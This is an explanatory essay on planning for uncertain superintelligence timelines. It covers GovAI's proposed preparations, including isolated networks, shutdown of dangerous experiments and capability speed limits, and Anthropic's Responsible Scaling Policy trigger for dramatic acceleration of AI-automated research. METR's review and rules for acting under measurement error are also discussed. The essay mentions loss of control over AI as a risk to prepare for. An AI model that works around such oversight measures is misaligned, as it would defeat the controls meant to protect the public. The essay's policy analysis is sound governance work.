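When credence in an outcome is in the tens of per cent, a plan that assumes it will happen or assumes it won't has a good chance of failing. In November 2026, Mowshowitz applied this to when superintelligence might arrive. He wrote that a plan is bad if it would take too long should superintelligence arrive in 2027, or if it assumes 2027 and has no fallback. He had not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

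A mixed plan might combine emergency measures for 2027 with research that takes years to finish. An example with invented values shows why mixed plans often do best.

| Plan | Value if the crucial events come in 2027 | Value if they come later | Best when the chance of 2027 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything for 2027 | 10 | −4 | Above 77% |
| Everything for later | 0 | 8 | Below 22% |
| Mixed | 7 | 6 | 22 to 77% |

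The mixed plan is never the best one in hindsight, but it is the best choice over more than half the range of credences. Forecasters who disagree about whether the chance is 30 or 60 per cent can therefore agree on the mixed plan. This holds only if the mixed plan is nearly as good as each specialised one. If splitting the money left both halves too small to work, planning for one future would be better.

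GovAI recommended early preparation in its September paper, partly because automation was moving so fast. In August, Anthropic reported that AI was completing 26 per cent of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. A government that waited for a settled forecast might have little time to prepare.

The paper proposes three priorities, which differ greatly in cost. The first is to find out what is happening, by placing auditors inside frontier companies and requiring reports on how much research AI does, how fast it is progressing and how companies divide their research spending. The second is to develop ways of steering an explosion, such as isolated computer networks, the ability to shut down dangerous experiments, a speed limit on capabilities and international agreements. The third is to prepare society, for example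 with emergency plans for cyberattacks, mass job losses and loss of control over AI.

Reporting rules are close to the precaution that costs 1, so they are worth adopting at low credences. The figures on research spending would also help settle whether extra computing power explains Anthropic's acceleration. Imposing a speed limit now would cost far more, so it needs a much higher credence. Developing the tools to verify a limit costs much less but takes time, so governments can fund that work now and decide about the limit later, when they know more.

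### Anthropic's threshold

A company or government can also promise in advance to act if a measurement reaches a certain level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes such a promise about the pace of AI progress. Under the version in force since 8 July, the threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there has been a "dramatic acceleration" in progress.

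Dramatic acceleration has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further. Dramatic acceleration, the second route, covers large accelerations that come before full automation. In May, METR had criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking these.

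"Double" here means making two years' progress in one year. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, together they make training nine times as effective. At double that rate, training would become 9 × 9, or 81, times as effective in a year.

In August, Anthropic published a risk report on its models as of 15 July. In the public version, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company had become less confident that it was below the threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly.

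*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as more hesitant. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". With the ninefold baseline, an acceleration of 1.97 gives a 76-fold improvement in a year and an acceleration of 2 gives 81-fold, a difference too small for any available measurement to detect.

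METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed what METR calls the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger. In the same week, Anthropic said in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it.

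Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. The company plans to pursue ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the commitment at this threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in a separate safety roadmap. Anthropic calls those goals public targets, not hard commitments. The company also recommends stricter standards for the whole industry, including security against the most capable states, but won't promise to meet them alone because, it argues, if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development.

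### When the error range straddles the trigger

METR's main analysis put the acceleration at 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval is a fair guide to what to believe, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is between 37 and 56 per cent, depending on whether the curve is centred on 1.9 or on the middle of the interval. The definition of the threshold doesn't say how to handle this uncertainty. A company could adopt any of three rules, which would take effect at very different times. The table assumes that the uncertainty stays proportional to the estimate.

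| Act when | Estimate needed |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is above 2 | 2.5 |
| The central estimate is above 2 | 2.0 |
| Any of the interval is above 2 | 1.4 |

If the speed-up grew by 10 per cent a month, the most cautious rule would trigger more than six months before the most demanding one.

The right rule depends on what action the trigger sets off. Better records and an outside review demand little of a company, so it should start them when there is a modest chance that it has crossed the line. A long pause demands much more and needs stronger evidence. One threshold can't serve both purposes well, and Anthropic allows that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might make sense for less demanding steps.

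A more precise measurement would still leave some doubt. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained past progress, whereas METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest sustained pace was 10 per cent above that average, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.7. People could also dispute whether "substantially" applies if, as Tadepalli believes, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

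Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met the threshold, and that decision affects how much scrutiny it must accept. A full outside review becomes compulsory when a heavily redacted risk report covers models that the company judges to have met the threshold, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. So a decision that the threshold has not yet been met can postpone a review in which outsiders might dispute it. Anthropic invited METR in without being certain that it had met the threshold, which counts in its favour, but a policy should not depend on the company volunteering for review.

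In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to respond sensibly to obvious danger, whatever their rules say. He also expects them to change a threshold or explain it away if crossing it looks harmless. He would like them to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, and to set a much higher bar for loosening a rule that is about to apply. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Outsiders can place little reliance on a promise that the company can rewrite on the day it applies, though revisions are reasonable while people are still learning how to measure acceleration.

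The delay before a review is published also matters. METR published its review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the August report describes. At ten times the old pace, about three years' worth of progress would happen in that time. A company that expects such a delay should set its trigger lower. If the speed-up grows by 10 per cent a month, the company would have to act on a reading of about 1.4 to be ready when the true figure reaches 2.
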